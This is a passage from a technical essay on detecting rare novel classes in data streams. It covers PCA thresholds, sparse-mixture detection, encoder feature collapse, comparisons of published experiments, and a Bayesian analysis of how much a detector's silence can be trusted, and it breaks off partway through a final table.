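Baik and colleagues proved the theorem only for complex-valued, bell-shaped data with at least as many examples as dimensions. They conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data, and later proofs confirmed it. A mixture of two classes isn't exactly bell-shaped, so the theorem applies only approximately here. Real embeddings also vary much more in some directions than in others. If people's handwriting differs mostly in slant, PCA will find slant first, and we can't tell from high variance alone whether a new class caused it. With several known classes, the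 new class adds another direction only if its centre lies outside the space that the other centres span.

Even above the threshold, PCA may poorly estimate the direction that separates the classes. With 10,000 examples in 768 dimensions, PCA can detect a class that makes up 5% of the examples and lies 3 spreads from the rest, but the direction it finds is about 45 degrees off. Along that direction, new images of the two classes would be only about 2.1 spreads apart.

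A method that uses more than variance can do better when the class is very small. Ten fives among 10,000 images in ten dimensions, at a separation of 5, add 0.025 to the variance, which is below the threshold of 0.032. But four or five of the ten fives would lie more than 6 spreads from the centre, compared with only about one in 10,000 familiar images. Someone who looked at the most distant images would probably notice the fives.

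In 768 dimensions, distance from the centre no longer works. The squared distance of a familiar image from the centre averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39, and a separation of 5 adds only 25 to it. In principle, one could find some classes that both PCA and distances miss by checking every group of ten images for a shared direction. But 10,000 images contain more than 10³³ groups of ten, which is too many to check, even though the data contain enough information to find these classes.

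### Noticing a class without finding its members

The problem is about the easiest when the direction is known, so each image reduces to a single number, and the familiar images follow a bell curve with a known centre and a spread of 1. For this case, Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, asked when a test can detect that a small fraction of the numbers comes from a second bell curve, shifted to the right.

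They write the share as n^(−β), so a larger β means a rarer class. The smallest detectable shift is then

√(2ρ ln n)

where ρ is β − ½ if β is between ½ and ¾, and (1 − √(1 − β))² if β is between ¾ and 1. Above this boundary, the best test's chances of missing the class and of raising a false alarm both approach zero as n grows. Below it, no test does better than guessing in the limit. Ingster found the boundary first and Jin found it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021).

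For ten fives among 10,000 images, β is ¾ and ρ is ¼, which gives a shift of about 2.1 spreads.

Reaching the boundary doesn't require knowing the share or the shift. Donoho and Jin use a statistic called higher criticism, which builds on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many cutoffs and keeps the largest result:

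(number beyond the cutoff − number expected) ÷ √(n × α × (1 − α))

Here α is the fraction of familiar images beyond the cutoff. The result is one number for the whole dataset, so it can indicate that something new is present but not which images are new.

Sorting them is harder. A five at the centre of its class is more likely to be new than familiar only if the shift exceeds

√(2 ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε))

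which is about 3.7 for a share of 0.1%. The table compares the two tasks for ten fives in 10,000 images. To keep the arithmetic simple, the detection test raises an alarm if at least two images lie more than 4 spreads out, which happens 4% of the time without any fives.

| Shift | Chance of an alarm | Fives that are individually more likely new than familiar |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 12% | 0.1 of 10 |
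| 3 | 58% | 2 of 10 |
| 3.7 | 96% | 5 of 10 |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 9 of 10 |

At a shift of 3, the alarm goes off more than half the time, but a cluster of the images that are probably new would hold only about two of the ten fives. At 3.7, it would hold about half of the fives and one familiar image. Picking out most of the fives requires a larger shift.

The table also shows that the 2.1 figure is a poor guide for a dataset of this size, because the boundary describes what happens as n grows without limit. At 2.1 spreads, ten fives barely change the number of extreme images. A better test than this one would help somewhat, but it couldn't make detection reliable. Donoho and Jin warn that close to the boundary the required sample sizes "can become enormous".

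More data help much more with detecting a new class than with sorting its examples from familiar ones. Donoho and Jin simulated a million examples, of which 1,000 were new and had a shift of 2.04. The new class's share is still 0.1% and the shift is slightly smaller than 2.1, but about 168 new examples should lie beyond 3 spreads, on top of some 1,350 familiar ones. That excess is more than four times the typical chance variation in the count, so it would be hard to miss. Yet if judged individually, only about nine of the 1,000 new examples would look more likely to be new than familiar. A longer stream doesn't make any one example easier to classify, because the second formula depends on the share and not on n.

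In AdapVAE's share test, recall would rise with the new class's share even if the encoder never improved and the model found the cluster every time. Half of a class's members become individually recognisable at a shift of 3.0 when the class's share is 1%, 2.8 when it is 2% and 1.7 when it is 20%. At a fixed separation of 3.5, the boundary that makes the fewest mistakes would put 74% of the fives on the new side at a share of 2%, and 91% at 20%.

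The sparse-mixture results assume that the background is known exactly, which it never is in practice. If one familiar image in 1,000 is a smudge that lies 4 spreads out, the test will flag ten smudges just as it would flag ten fives. The bell shape matters less. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives the boundary for a much wider range of distributions and shows that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions.

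*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that the new class's spread also affects the boundary. With a shift of 2.1 and a spread of 1, about 3% of the fives lie beyond 4 on the same scale. With a spread of 2, about 17% do. A more spread-out class can therefore be easier to detect, even though its members resemble one another less and form a worse cluster.

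### How an encoder can hide a new class

These calculations take the separation as given, but it depends on the encoder. If an encoder trained on the digits 0 to 4 places fives exactly where it places threes, the separation is zero, and having more fives would not make them easier to find.

An encoder is not guaranteed to keep the differences that matter for a class nobody has seen. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method is guaranteed to beat chance without some assumption about what the new inputs will be like. Choosing an encoder amounts to assuming that a new class will differ in ways the encoder keeps.

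Training an encoder to tell known classes apart does little to make it keep other information. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, notes that a classifier with k classes needs only about log₂ k bits of information per image, so three bits are enough for six classes. The network may therefore drop the details that distinguish a five from a three.

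Feature collapse occurs when the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two classes of points on a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost into a line, and a point that had been far from both classes landed on top of one of them. In the type of model the paper studies, training directly encourages collapse because part of the training score improves as the embeddings become more alike.

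They then trained two such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the models could recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. One model scored 0.959 with an encoder designed to preserve distances but only 0.498 with an ordinary encoder, although its accuracy on the known classes fell only from 95.7% to 93.6%. The second model's score fell less, from 0.958 to 0.876. The two encoders also had different architectures, so preserving distances may not explain the whole difference.

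High accuracy on the known classes doesn't rule out feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks that both classified a simple dataset with about 99% accuracy, though one had collapsed features.

The usual remedy is to limit how much the encoder can shrink or stretch distances:

lower limit × input distance ≤ embedding distance ≤ upper limit × input distance

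The lower limit keeps the encoder from merging different inputs, and the upper limit keeps tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps in the output. For images, though, distance between inputs is a poor guide to meaning. Moving a five two pixels to the left can change many pixel values, but the image still shows a five. An encoder that preserved pixel distances perfectly would therefore be no better than the raw pixels.

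Another possible remedy is to train the encoder with a decoder that must reproduce the image, as AdapVAE does, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that some features collapsed completely despite a reconstruction term, while the limits on distance did reduce collapse. Those encoders learned from labelled images of the known classes. AdapVAE has no labels and must also reproduce the fives as they arrive, so it may be less prone to collapse, but the decoder doesn't rule it out.

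### Missing familiar features

Novel images don't always score high for a known class. An image classifier computes a score for each known class by adding up the features it has detected, such as fur or wheels, with weights that depend on the class. If even the highest score is low, the image is probably novel. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that this simple test works well mainly because a novel object lacks familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in it.

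In a network trained on six of CIFAR-10's classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes strongly activated about six. In a second experiment, the objects in photographs of known classes were blurred to find out which features depended on the object rather than the background. For the photograph with the strongest novelty signal, the highest class score was about 7.5 points below normal. The loss of features that normally count towards that class accounted for 6.2 of those points.

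Clustering relies on distances between embeddings, and these distances were far less informative than the class scores. On CIFAR-10, the highest class score gave an AUROC of 0.883, while the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for spread, gave 0.597. In a plot of the embeddings, the six known classes formed separate clusters around the edge, and the four novel classes mostly overlapped in the middle. An encoder like this could reliably flag unfamiliar images but still provide little basis for dividing them into groups.

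The hypothesis also predicts that the hardest new classes to detect will be those that share most of their features with a known class, because they will get a high score for that class. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". Fives and threes have almost the same lower half, which may partly explain why they get confused.

Training on a wider range of classes seems to help. Dietterich and Guyer treated ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, as known and another ten as novel. Training on the other 80 classes as well raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The extra classes also gave the network nine times as many images, so some of the gain may come from more data. Distance still separated novel images from known ones poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.588 after the extra training.

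### Lost or merely unused?

A method may miss a class because the encoder lost the information needed to distinguish it, or because the method didn't use that information. Garrepalli separates these cases with what he calls an oracle, a detector trained on embeddings labelled as known or unknown. No real system would have such labels. If the oracle succeeds where an ordinary novelty score fails, the embeddings contain the needed information. He also trained encoders on all the classes, including those treated as unknown, to see how much a better encoder could improve detection.

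The table gives the best AUROC in each case. "Hybrid" encoders learned to reproduce images as well as to classify them.

| Encoder and dataset | Ordinary score | Oracle detector | Oracle detector and encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| Hybrid, CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.803 | 0.822 |
| Hybrid, CIFAR-100 | 0.724 | 0.828 | 0.857 |

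For the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, the scoring accounts for about three fifths of the gap between the first and last columns, and the encoder for the rest. Adding reconstruction preserved much more information, raising the oracle's result from 0.905 to 0.983, but barely improved the ordinary score. On CIFAR-100, the best combination reached only 0.857, which suggests that the network or the images limit the result.

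These figures probably overstate what clustering could achieve. Half of the images used to train the oracle detector were novel, so its success doesn't mean an unsupervised method could find the same classes at a share of 1%. The specially trained encoders had also seen the test images. And the oracle only has to separate known images from unknown ones, which is easier than grouping the unknown images by class.

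The same approach would work for AdapVAE's failure at 1%. If a classifier trained on labelled embeddings couldn't tell the fives from the other digits, the encoder would be the cause, and changing the birth move wouldn't help.

### Frozen or updated encoders

A system can use a fixed, pretrained encoder or keep training the encoder as the stream arrives.

A frozen encoder always gives the same image the same embedding, so the system can store embeddings and cluster them later. Storing embeddings for 10,000 images, with 768 numbers each, takes about 31 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Clustering them together keeps all hundred fives in one pool instead of leaving ten in each batch. By the PCA threshold, pooling the whole stream lowers the smallest visible share from 10.9% to 3.2%. If the encoder changes, the stored embeddings and the totals calculated from them go out of date, because the same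 image would now get a different embedding.

The main risk of freezing the encoder is that the separation can't improve. General-purpose encoders also tend to have many dimensions, which raises the PCA threshold. Most of the variation may lie in far fewer than 768 directions, so the threshold for real embeddings could be lower than the formula suggests. Discarding dimensions blindly can shrink the separation. If the difference between fives and threes is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, keeping only ten reduces a separation of 3 to about 0.34, which PCA on 10,000 images couldn't detect whatever the new class's share of the images.

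The encoder's training data also matters. Han, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) found in *AutoNovel* that starting with labels for the known classes made the encoder too specialised to represent new ones well. They instead start by training it to predict which of four angles an image was rotated by, which needs no labels. They then use the labels to update only the last part of the encoder. But the first stage includes unlabelled images of the new classes, so the encoder learns from those classes before clustering begins. In a stream, the encoder can't learn from a class that hasn't arrived yet.

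Updating the encoder on the stream gives it a chance to learn what a five looks like, but there must then be enough fives to shape the embeddings as well as to form a cluster. At a 1% share, 99 of every 100 new training images show something else. Training on the fives can even remove the evidence that they are new, because, as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out, an input far from the training data is no longer far away once it becomes part of that data.

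Updated encoders also need protection against forgetting earlier classes. Replaying stored or generated examples of those classes provides it but dilutes the new class. AdapVAE replays one generated image for every five real ones, which lowers the new class's share only slightly, but one replayed image for every real image would halve it. This affects detection less than it affects the share, because the total number of images also grows. By the PCA threshold, AdapVAE's rate of replay raises the smallest detectable share of the real images by about 10%, and equal numbers of replayed and real images raise it by about 41%. A system could avoid this increase by using the replayed images to train the networks and leaving them out when it looks for new clusters, though the encoder would still see fewer fives in each training step.

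A frozen encoder therefore looks like the better choice for a very rare class, if it was trained on images varied enough to separate that class from the known ones. An updated encoder looks better when the new class is common enough for the network to learn from it, or when the stream looks nothing like the images available beforehand. This comparison rests on arithmetic and on tests of related tasks. Most of those tests used encoders trained with labels on only a few classes, and a large general-purpose encoder may behave quite differently. A direct test would change only the encoder and keep the stream, the new class's share of it and the clustering rule the same.

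Nobody can measure the separation of a class before it appears, but hiding a known class gives an estimate. *A Practical Approach to Novel Class Discovery in Tabular Data* (Troisemaine, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2023) chooses the settings of its methods by treating some known classes as novel and measuring how well each setting recovers them. It found that methods with many settings tend to fit the hidden classes too closely. The same procedure could compare encoders, as long as their training also excludes the hidden class.

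## Do other experiments show the same pattern?

In most experiments that made new classes rarer, models were worse at finding them. But none of these experiments shows a jump like AdapVAE's between 1% and 2%, and the separation between classes often had a large effect even when the new class's share of the data was fixed. Some of the evidence comes from data streams, where researchers can set the share directly, and the rest comes from image collections in which some classes are much larger than others.

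### New classes at 5% to 30% of a stream

Komorniczak generated 1,950 artificial streams, each with 40,000 examples in chunks of 200. Every example had 50 features, and every stream started with two known classes. In 1,800 of the streams, each new class had a share of 5% to 30%, and the task was to raise an alarm when the data changed. In the other 150, the share was always 20%, and the task was to label each input as known or novel. Separation ranged from 1.0 to 3.0 in both tasks. It is a setting in the data generator, so 3.0 doesn't necessarily mean three spreads.

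Komorniczak's own method, OWADD, trains an autoencoder on the first chunk and measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces each later input. Inputs from a new class should produce larger errors. To check a chunk, OWADD randomly draws 30 errors from that chunk and 30 from a store of earlier errors, then tests whether the recent ones are larger on average. It does this 15 times and raises an alarm if at least five of the tests are significant.

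In streams with shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, new classes were easier to spot at the higher shares. Changes in the known classes were easier to spot than new classes.

OWADD's alarm rule probably has a fairly sharp threshold just below that range. Its test compares the difference in average error with the variation within the samples, and a few extreme errors increase both. If a new class is very distant and its errors are all about equally large, a sample of 30 needs at least three novel examples for the test to be significant. When the class makes up 5% of a chunk, the chunk has ten novel examples, and only about 17% of samples include three or more, so roughly one chunk in nine would set off an alarm. At 10%, about 61% of samples include enough, and almost every chunk would. OWADD could still detect a class at 5% after several chunks, but the delay would come from using 30 errors per sample,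 and greater separation wouldn't remove it.

The second task shows the effect of separation. The table gives results for streams with five new classes, each at a 20% share.

| Method | Novel inputs recognised at 1.0 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 | Known inputs wrongly flagged at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 47% | 93% | 99.6% | 31% |
| MINAS | 6% | 33% | 80% | 3% |
| One-class boundary | 73% | 95% | 99% | 52% |
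| Classifier confidence | 47% | 58% | 58% | 3% |
| OWADD | 42% | 73% | 92% | 16% |

Every method recognised more novel inputs as separation increased, but the size of the improvement varied widely. At a separation of 1.0, MINAS flagged 6% of novel inputs and 3% of known ones, so it barely distinguished them. At 3.0, it flagged 80% of novel inputs and few known ones. The confidence method, which flags an input if a classifier gives every class a probability below 0.9, stopped improving after 2.0. This may be because a classifier can give a class a high probability even when the input lies far from all its training data.

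The one-class method draws a boundary around the known inputs and flags everything outside it. It appears to do best at low separation, but it also wrongly flagged about half of the known inputs at every separation. Its settings allow up to half of the training data to fall outside the boundary.

Testing other shares of novel inputs wouldn't have changed the fraction that OWADD recognised. It labels each input using only that input's error, and its model of the known classes stayed fixed in this test, so a novel input gets the same label whether there are ten other novel inputs or a hundred. The share would still affect the fraction of flags that are correct. In a chunk with 40 novel inputs and 160 known ones, the rates at 3.0 mean that about 87% of MINAS's flags and 44% of ECSMiner's would be correct. With ten novel inputs and 190 known ones, the same rates would give 58% and 14%.

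These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Komorniczak tuned every method on the same kinds of stream before the tests. They also measure only recognition. OWADD doesn't group the inputs it flags, so its 92% doesn't measure whether a new class would get its own cluster.

### Going down to 2%

*Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (Li, Malialis and Polycarpou, 2026) tested new classes that made up smaller shares of the data. Its system, SCIL, starts with labelled examples of the known classes and receives no labels after that. It assigns each input to a known class, then checks how well an autoencoder reproduces it. If the error is larger than that of any stored example of that class, SCIL puts the input in a buffer. Once the buffer holds 30 inputs, SCIL treats them as a new class and trains a new model.

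The SCIL experiments used four datasets with one large class and several small ones, at imbalance rates of 2%, 5% and 10%. The miss rate was below 10% even at the 2% imbalance rate, and it fell as the small classes became more common. On some datasets it reached zero. A combined score that depends on the recall of every class barely changed.

This fits the pattern in the digit test, but the miss rate is a different measure. It counts every small-class example that SCIL assigned to the large class, including examples from classes that were known and labeled from the start. It wouldn't count examples from a new class that SCIL put in with another small class.

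At least one of the datasets was also very easy. Blob's classes are bell-shaped in three dimensions with a spread of 1, and according to its published centres, every new class is at least 8.7 spreads from the nearest existing class. By the earlier one-dimensional calculation for a Dirichlet process mixture, a single example has to be only 4.8 spreads away to get its own cluster. A low miss rate at 2% on data this easy is little guide to what would happen with fives and threes.

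SCIL's rule depends on the number of inputs in the buffer, but the new class's share of the stream affects which inputs end up there. If a new class makes up 2% of the stream, collecting 30 of its members takes about 1,500 inputs from the stream. The error limit for the large class is the highest error among 1,000 stored examples, so about one familiar input in 1,000 should exceed it by chance. That would add only one or two familiar inputs to the 30 novel ones. If the new class made up 0.1% of the stream, novel and familiar inputs would enter the buffer at about the same rate, and SCIL would open a "new class" that was half familiar inputs.

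Li and colleagues also tested SCIL on 10,000 digit images in which zeros were the large class. SCIL started with 0 and 1 as known classes, and the other eight digits appeared later. The geometric mean of its recalls across the classes averaged 0.92, compared with 0.76 for MINAS. This score is zero if any class has zero recall, so it penalizes a complete miss much more than the adjusted Rand index does. But it can still be high when recall for one class is low. With ten digits, a recall of 43% for one and 100% for the other nine also gives 0.92. Li and colleagues tested the digits at only one level of imbalance, so the result can't show where detection begins to fail.

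### Changing how a stream arrives

Researchers choose more than a class's share when they turn a dataset into a stream. Gaudreault tested four algorithms on 24 datasets, starting from a standard arrangement and changing one feature of it at a time. For the datasets with two classes, the table shows the average change in M1, which combines success at recognising novel and known examples. ECHO and ECSMiner receive some true labels as the stream runs, while MINAS and ECSMinerWF (ECSMiner without feedback) receive none.

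| Change from the standard arrangement | MINAS | ECHO | ECSMiner | ECSMinerWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New class arrives after a delay | +0.124 | +0.103 | +0.011 | +0.137 |
| 80% of known examples used for initial training, up from 20% | +0.071 | +0.038 | −0.232 | −0.095 |
| Examples of each class arrive in long runs | +0.025 | +0.072 | −0.026 | +0.068 |

These changes are measured from each algorithm's own starting score, but they are large enough to reverse a ranking. ECSMiner would have needed an initial lead of more than 0.30 to stay ahead of MINAS when the training portion rose from 20% to 80%.

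Using more known examples for training also raises the new class's share of the stream, because fewer known examples are left for it. For example, if a dataset has 10,000 known examples and 1,000 novel ones, training on 20% of the known examples makes the new class 11% of the stream. Training on 80% makes it 33%, although the stream still has 1,000 novel examples. ECSMiner did worse with more training examples, so a higher share doesn't guarantee better detection.

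However, this result doesn't isolate the effect of share, because the stream also gets shorter. In the same example, it would shrink from 9,000 examples to 3,000, leaving less time to learn the new class. Gaudreault saw this on Adult, a dataset of 45,222 records, where ECSMiner had only begun to improve, after about 16,000 examples, when the shorter stream ended.

The experiment in the last row of the table comes closest to separating the effect of the new class's overall share from the effect of how many of its examples arrive together. In the standard arrangement, each class is equally likely to supply the next example, while in the most bunched one, the class that supplied the last example has 1,000 times the weight of any other. With two classes, this weighting produces runs of about 1,000 examples, so the local share of the new class swings between 0% and 100%.

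Bunching novel examples together should help any method that needs many of them in its buffer at once, and on two-class data it slightly helped three of the four algorithms. With more than two classes, it lowered M1 for three of the four, by 0.169 for ECSMiner. The effect also varied greatly between datasets. In one stream that began with a run of novel examples, ECHO's score fell to zero when known examples arrived, because it recognised none of them. In another, ECHO's score dropped similarly but recovered, and ECHO then did much better than in the standard arrangement.

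Some of these differences may come from the scoring and tuning. When a new class arrives late, an algorithm can't miss it before then, which could raise the average M1 even if detection doesn't improve. Gaudreault also tuned each algorithm on the standard arrangement, which may have worsened results on the other arrangements.

### New objects in cluttered scenes

In the digit images, the new digit fills the frame. For a harder test, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *NovelCraft*, collected images from a modified version of the video game Minecraft, in which a software agent explores a landscape and gathers materials to build a pogo stick. In some runs, they added an unfamiliar object, such as a jukebox, that was sometimes far away or partly hidden. They kept images in which the object filled at least 1% of the picture.

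Even flagging these images was difficult, although the scoring gave novel images 25% of the total weight. To catch 95% of them, the best of five detectors also flagged 78% of the ordinary images. About 29% of its flags were correct, compared with 25% if it had flagged every image. A large share of novel images helps little if the new object barely changes the embedding.

They also tested generalised category discovery, in which some classes have labels and the unlabelled images include both those classes and new ones. The model has to sort all the unlabelled images into groups. This is easier than clustering a stream because the model can use the whole collection at once.

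The unlabelled set had 873 images of five known classes and 332 of five new ones, so each new class averaged about 66 images, or 5.5% of the set. Feeney and colleagues gave the model the number of classes. It grouped 83.9% of the images from known classes correctly, but only 41.9% of those from new classes. Many new classes ended up in the group for the standard scene, which is the equivalent of fives joining the threes. Images from a small known class also joined a larger new one, despite the labels.

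The model used a version of k-means, which tends to make clusters of similar size, and this may explain some of its errors. Feeney and colleagues also tried a mixture model that lets clusters have different sizes and spreads. Its accuracy on new classes was slightly lower, at 39.1%, so equal-sized clusters can't be the whole explanation. The new objects were small parts of familiar scenes, and poor separation probably accounts for many of the errors. But the experiment didn't vary either the class sizes or the separation, so it can't measure how much each contributed.

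### When a few classes dominate

Feeney and colleagues noted in 2022 that few researchers had studied category discovery with severe class imbalance. Two papers from 2025 studied it using long-tailed collections, in which a few classes have many images and most have few.

In *Generalized Category Discovery under the Long-Tailed Distribution*, Zhao and Han (2025) removed photographs from CIFAR-100 to make its 100 classes more unequal in size. Eighty classes had some labelled images, and 20 were new. The table shows their method's accuracy and two estimates of the total number of classes. The first uses k-means, and the second, which is their own, counts density peaks, which are images in more crowded surroundings than any of their near neighbours.

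| Largest class ÷ smallest | Accuracy on known classes | Accuracy on new classes | Classes estimated with k-means | Classes estimated from density peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 35.6% | 87 | 89 |
| 10 | 80.1% | 33.7% | 78 | 86 |
| 20 | 75.3% | 30.2% | 65 | 80 |

Accuracy on new classes fell gradually as classes became rarer. Accuracy on known classes fell too, so rarity lowers accuracy even when a class has labels. Removing images reduces both the number of images in a rare class and its share of the dataset, so this test can't separate their effects.

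The estimated numbers of classes show the missed classes more clearly. On the full, balanced CIFAR-100, k-means estimated 100 classes, the correct number, and density peaks estimated 109. With unequal classes, both methods estimated too few, and their estimates fell as the imbalance grew. Zhao and Han attribute this to the smallest classes becoming even smaller and easier to overlook.

At a ratio of 20, their estimate of 80 classes is closer to the truth than the k-means estimate of 65. But 80 is also the number of classes that already had labels, and their search never goes below it. If each known class keeps its own group, an estimate of 80 leaves no groups for the 20 new classes. The k-means estimates of 78 and 65 are both below the number of labelled classes.

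The density estimate of the number of classes also depends on how many neighbours the method compares when deciding whether two peaks belong to the same class. On a long-tailed set of 100 classes from ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, raising this setting from 10 to 40 lowered the estimate from 146 to 65. At the usual setting of 30, the estimate was 79. A finding that a collection contains no more classes may therefore depend as much on this setting as on the images.

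The problem also appears in datasets that were not artificially thinned. In a collection of plant specimens from 683 species, k-means found 520 and density peaks found 586. In a wildlife collection with 8,142 species, both methods missed about a quarter.

Hoang (2025) avoids this problem in *Long-Tailed Learning for Generalized Category Discovery* by giving every model the true number of classes. This makes the task easier, because the models only have to put the images in the right groups, not also find out how many groups there are. Hoang compared 11 methods on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. If class sizes fall exponentially, the roughly 9,800 training images include about 450 in the largest class and four or five in the smallest. The table shows accuracy on the new classes for some of the methods.

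| Method | Frequent new classes | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 32.9% | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| Original GCD method | 41.9% | 54.2% | 49.8% |
| OpenCon | 55.8% | 48.9% | 15.3% |
| BaCon | 73.7% | 66.1% | 59.8% |
| Hoang's method | 79.6% | 73.1% | 68.8% |

Ten of the 11 methods did worse on rare new classes than on frequent ones, by 11 to 41 points. The exception was the original GCD method. Some classes can also be easier to recognise than others, so some of the gap in any one method may not be due to class size.

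Hoang's method scored 80.9% on frequent known classes and 69.2% on rare ones, nearly the same as on the new classes, so whether a class was new made almost no difference. When the number of classes was given, most of the remaining difficulty came from having few examples.

Hoang also tested several levels of imbalance. When the ratio of largest to smallest class rose from 20 to 150, 10 of the 11 methods became less accurate on new classes, but only four lost accuracy at every step. The changes were often small enough to be due to chance, and the results don't include error bars.

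Assuming that classes have equal sizes had a larger effect. Hoang's method assigns temporary labels to unlabelled images using an estimate of each class's size. Replacing that estimate with equal sizes lowered accuracy on new classes from 73.8% to 58.7%. Estimating the sizes with k-means, instead of a clustering method designed for long-tailed data, lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

### Comparing the studies

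The table lists the smallest class in each experiment. It leaves out Gaudreault's tests, which changed the share only indirectly.

| Study | Smallest share or count | Separation | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdapVAE digit test | 1% (100 images) | Unknown | Recall in new clusters | No cluster at 1%, 76.1% recall at 2% |
| Komorniczak, alarms | 5% (10 per chunk) | Generator setting of 1.0 to 3.0 | Distance between alarms and real changes | New classes easier to spot at higher shares |
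| Komorniczak, recognition | 20% (40 per chunk) | Generator setting of 1.0 to 3.0 | Novel inputs flagged | 6% to 99.6%, depending on method and separation |
| Li and colleagues | 2% | At least 8.7 spreads in Blob | Small-class examples taken for the large class | Under 10% missed |
| Feeney and colleagues | About 66 images per new class (5.5%) | Unknown | Images grouped correctly | 41.9% for new classes |
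| Zhao and Han | One twentieth of the largest class | Unknown | Average accuracy per class | 30.2% for new classes |
| Hoang | About five images | Unknown | Accuracy on a balanced test set | 68.8% for rare new classes |

Plotting these results against share and drawing a curve through them would be a mistake, because the experiments differed in other ways too. Hoang's model had labels for 80 related classes, was given the number of new classes, and could process the whole collection repeatedly. AdapVAE had none of these advantages, so Hoang's 68.8% for classes with perhaps a few dozen images or fewer doesn't mean that AdapVAE should have found 100 fives.

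The shares also refer to windows of different sizes. Except in the digit test, the smallest class detected was the smallest the researchers tried, so the method's limit could be lower. None of the studies gives the probability that a new cluster forms, which is needed to determine the smallest detectable share.

The same method can get very different scores in two papers. Zhao and Han report that the original GCD method was 28.1% accurate on the new classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100 when the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. Hoang reports 58.7% for that method at a ratio of 20, which should be harder. Both used 80 known classes and 20 new ones. The gap of about 30 points is larger than the effect of changing the imbalance for any method in either paper.

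## How far can a report of nothing new be trusted?

In the experiments so far, researchers knew that a new class was present and checked whether the model had found it. Someone watching a live stream has only the model's output. If the model has opened no new cluster, the stream may contain nothing new, or it may contain a new class that is too rare, or too similar to a known class, for the model to detect.

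Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the lack of an alert should change one's mind. Suppose that, before looking at the output, one puts the chance of a novel class in this window at 20%. The detector raises a false alarm in 5% of the windows that contain nothing new, and raises an alert in 90% of those that contain a novel class. If there is no alert, the chance that a novel class is present is

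(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 2.6%

The numerator is the chance that a new class is present and the detector misses it. The denominator adds the chance that no new class is present and the detector reports none. The table repeats the calculation for other detectors.

| Chance of an alert if a novel class is present | Chance that one is present after no alert |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
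| 25% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

In the first row, the class is so small that its presence doesn't raise the chance of an alert above the false alarm rate. The lack of an alert therefore gives no information about whether the class is present, and the belief stays at 20%.

Usually nobody knows what share a new class would have. Suppose the 20% chance of a new class is split evenly between a class with a 5% share and one with a 1% share. The detector finds the larger class 90% of the time, but it finds the smaller one no more often than it raises false alarms. After no alert, the chance of the larger class falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the chance of the smaller one rises slightly, from 10% to 11%.

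A long quiet period is stronger evidence than a short one only if each window gives the detector a fresh chance to find a new class. For example, a detector might always find half of all possible new classes but miss the other half, except by false alarm, because the encoder puts them right on top of known classes. One quiet window would then lower the probability that a new class is present from 20% to 11%, and nine more would leave it at 11%. If the detector instead had a 50% chance of finding any new class, independently in each window, ten quiet windows would lower the probability to about 0.02%.

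The chance of an alert is also different from recall. Suppose a model opens a cluster for the fives in one run out of ten, and that cluster then holds 95% of them. Using the 95% recall in Bayes' rule would put the chance of a missed class at 1.3%, but the correct figure, which uses the 10% chance of an alert, is 19%.

### Measuring the chance of an alert

Troisemaine and colleagues hid known classes to choose their methods' settings, and the same approach can measure the chance of detecting a new class. Researchers insert examples of the hidden class into test streams at several shares, such as 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. At each share, they run the detector on many streams, each with a new random choice of examples and a new order, and plot the fraction of runs that raise an alert. The smallest detectable share for that class is the share at which this detection curve reaches the chosen probability,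 such as 90%. The fraction of runs at 0% that raise an alert is the false-alarm rate.

The researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as an alert. AdapVAE usually produced a cluster of mixed digits, so treating every extra cluster as an alert would routinely cause false alarms. A stricter rule might require a person to recognise a common subject in ten members of the cluster. The measured chance of an alert then reflects the combined performance of the model and the reviewer, which is what matters in practice.

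Reliable figures require more runs than most published tests used. If a detector finds the class in all five of five runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, because a detector that misses 45% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The next table applies the same calculation to longer series and uses the highest plausible miss rate in Bayes' rule with the 20% and 5% used earlier.

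| Successes without a miss | Miss rate could be as high as | Chance of a novel class after no alert, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10.6% |
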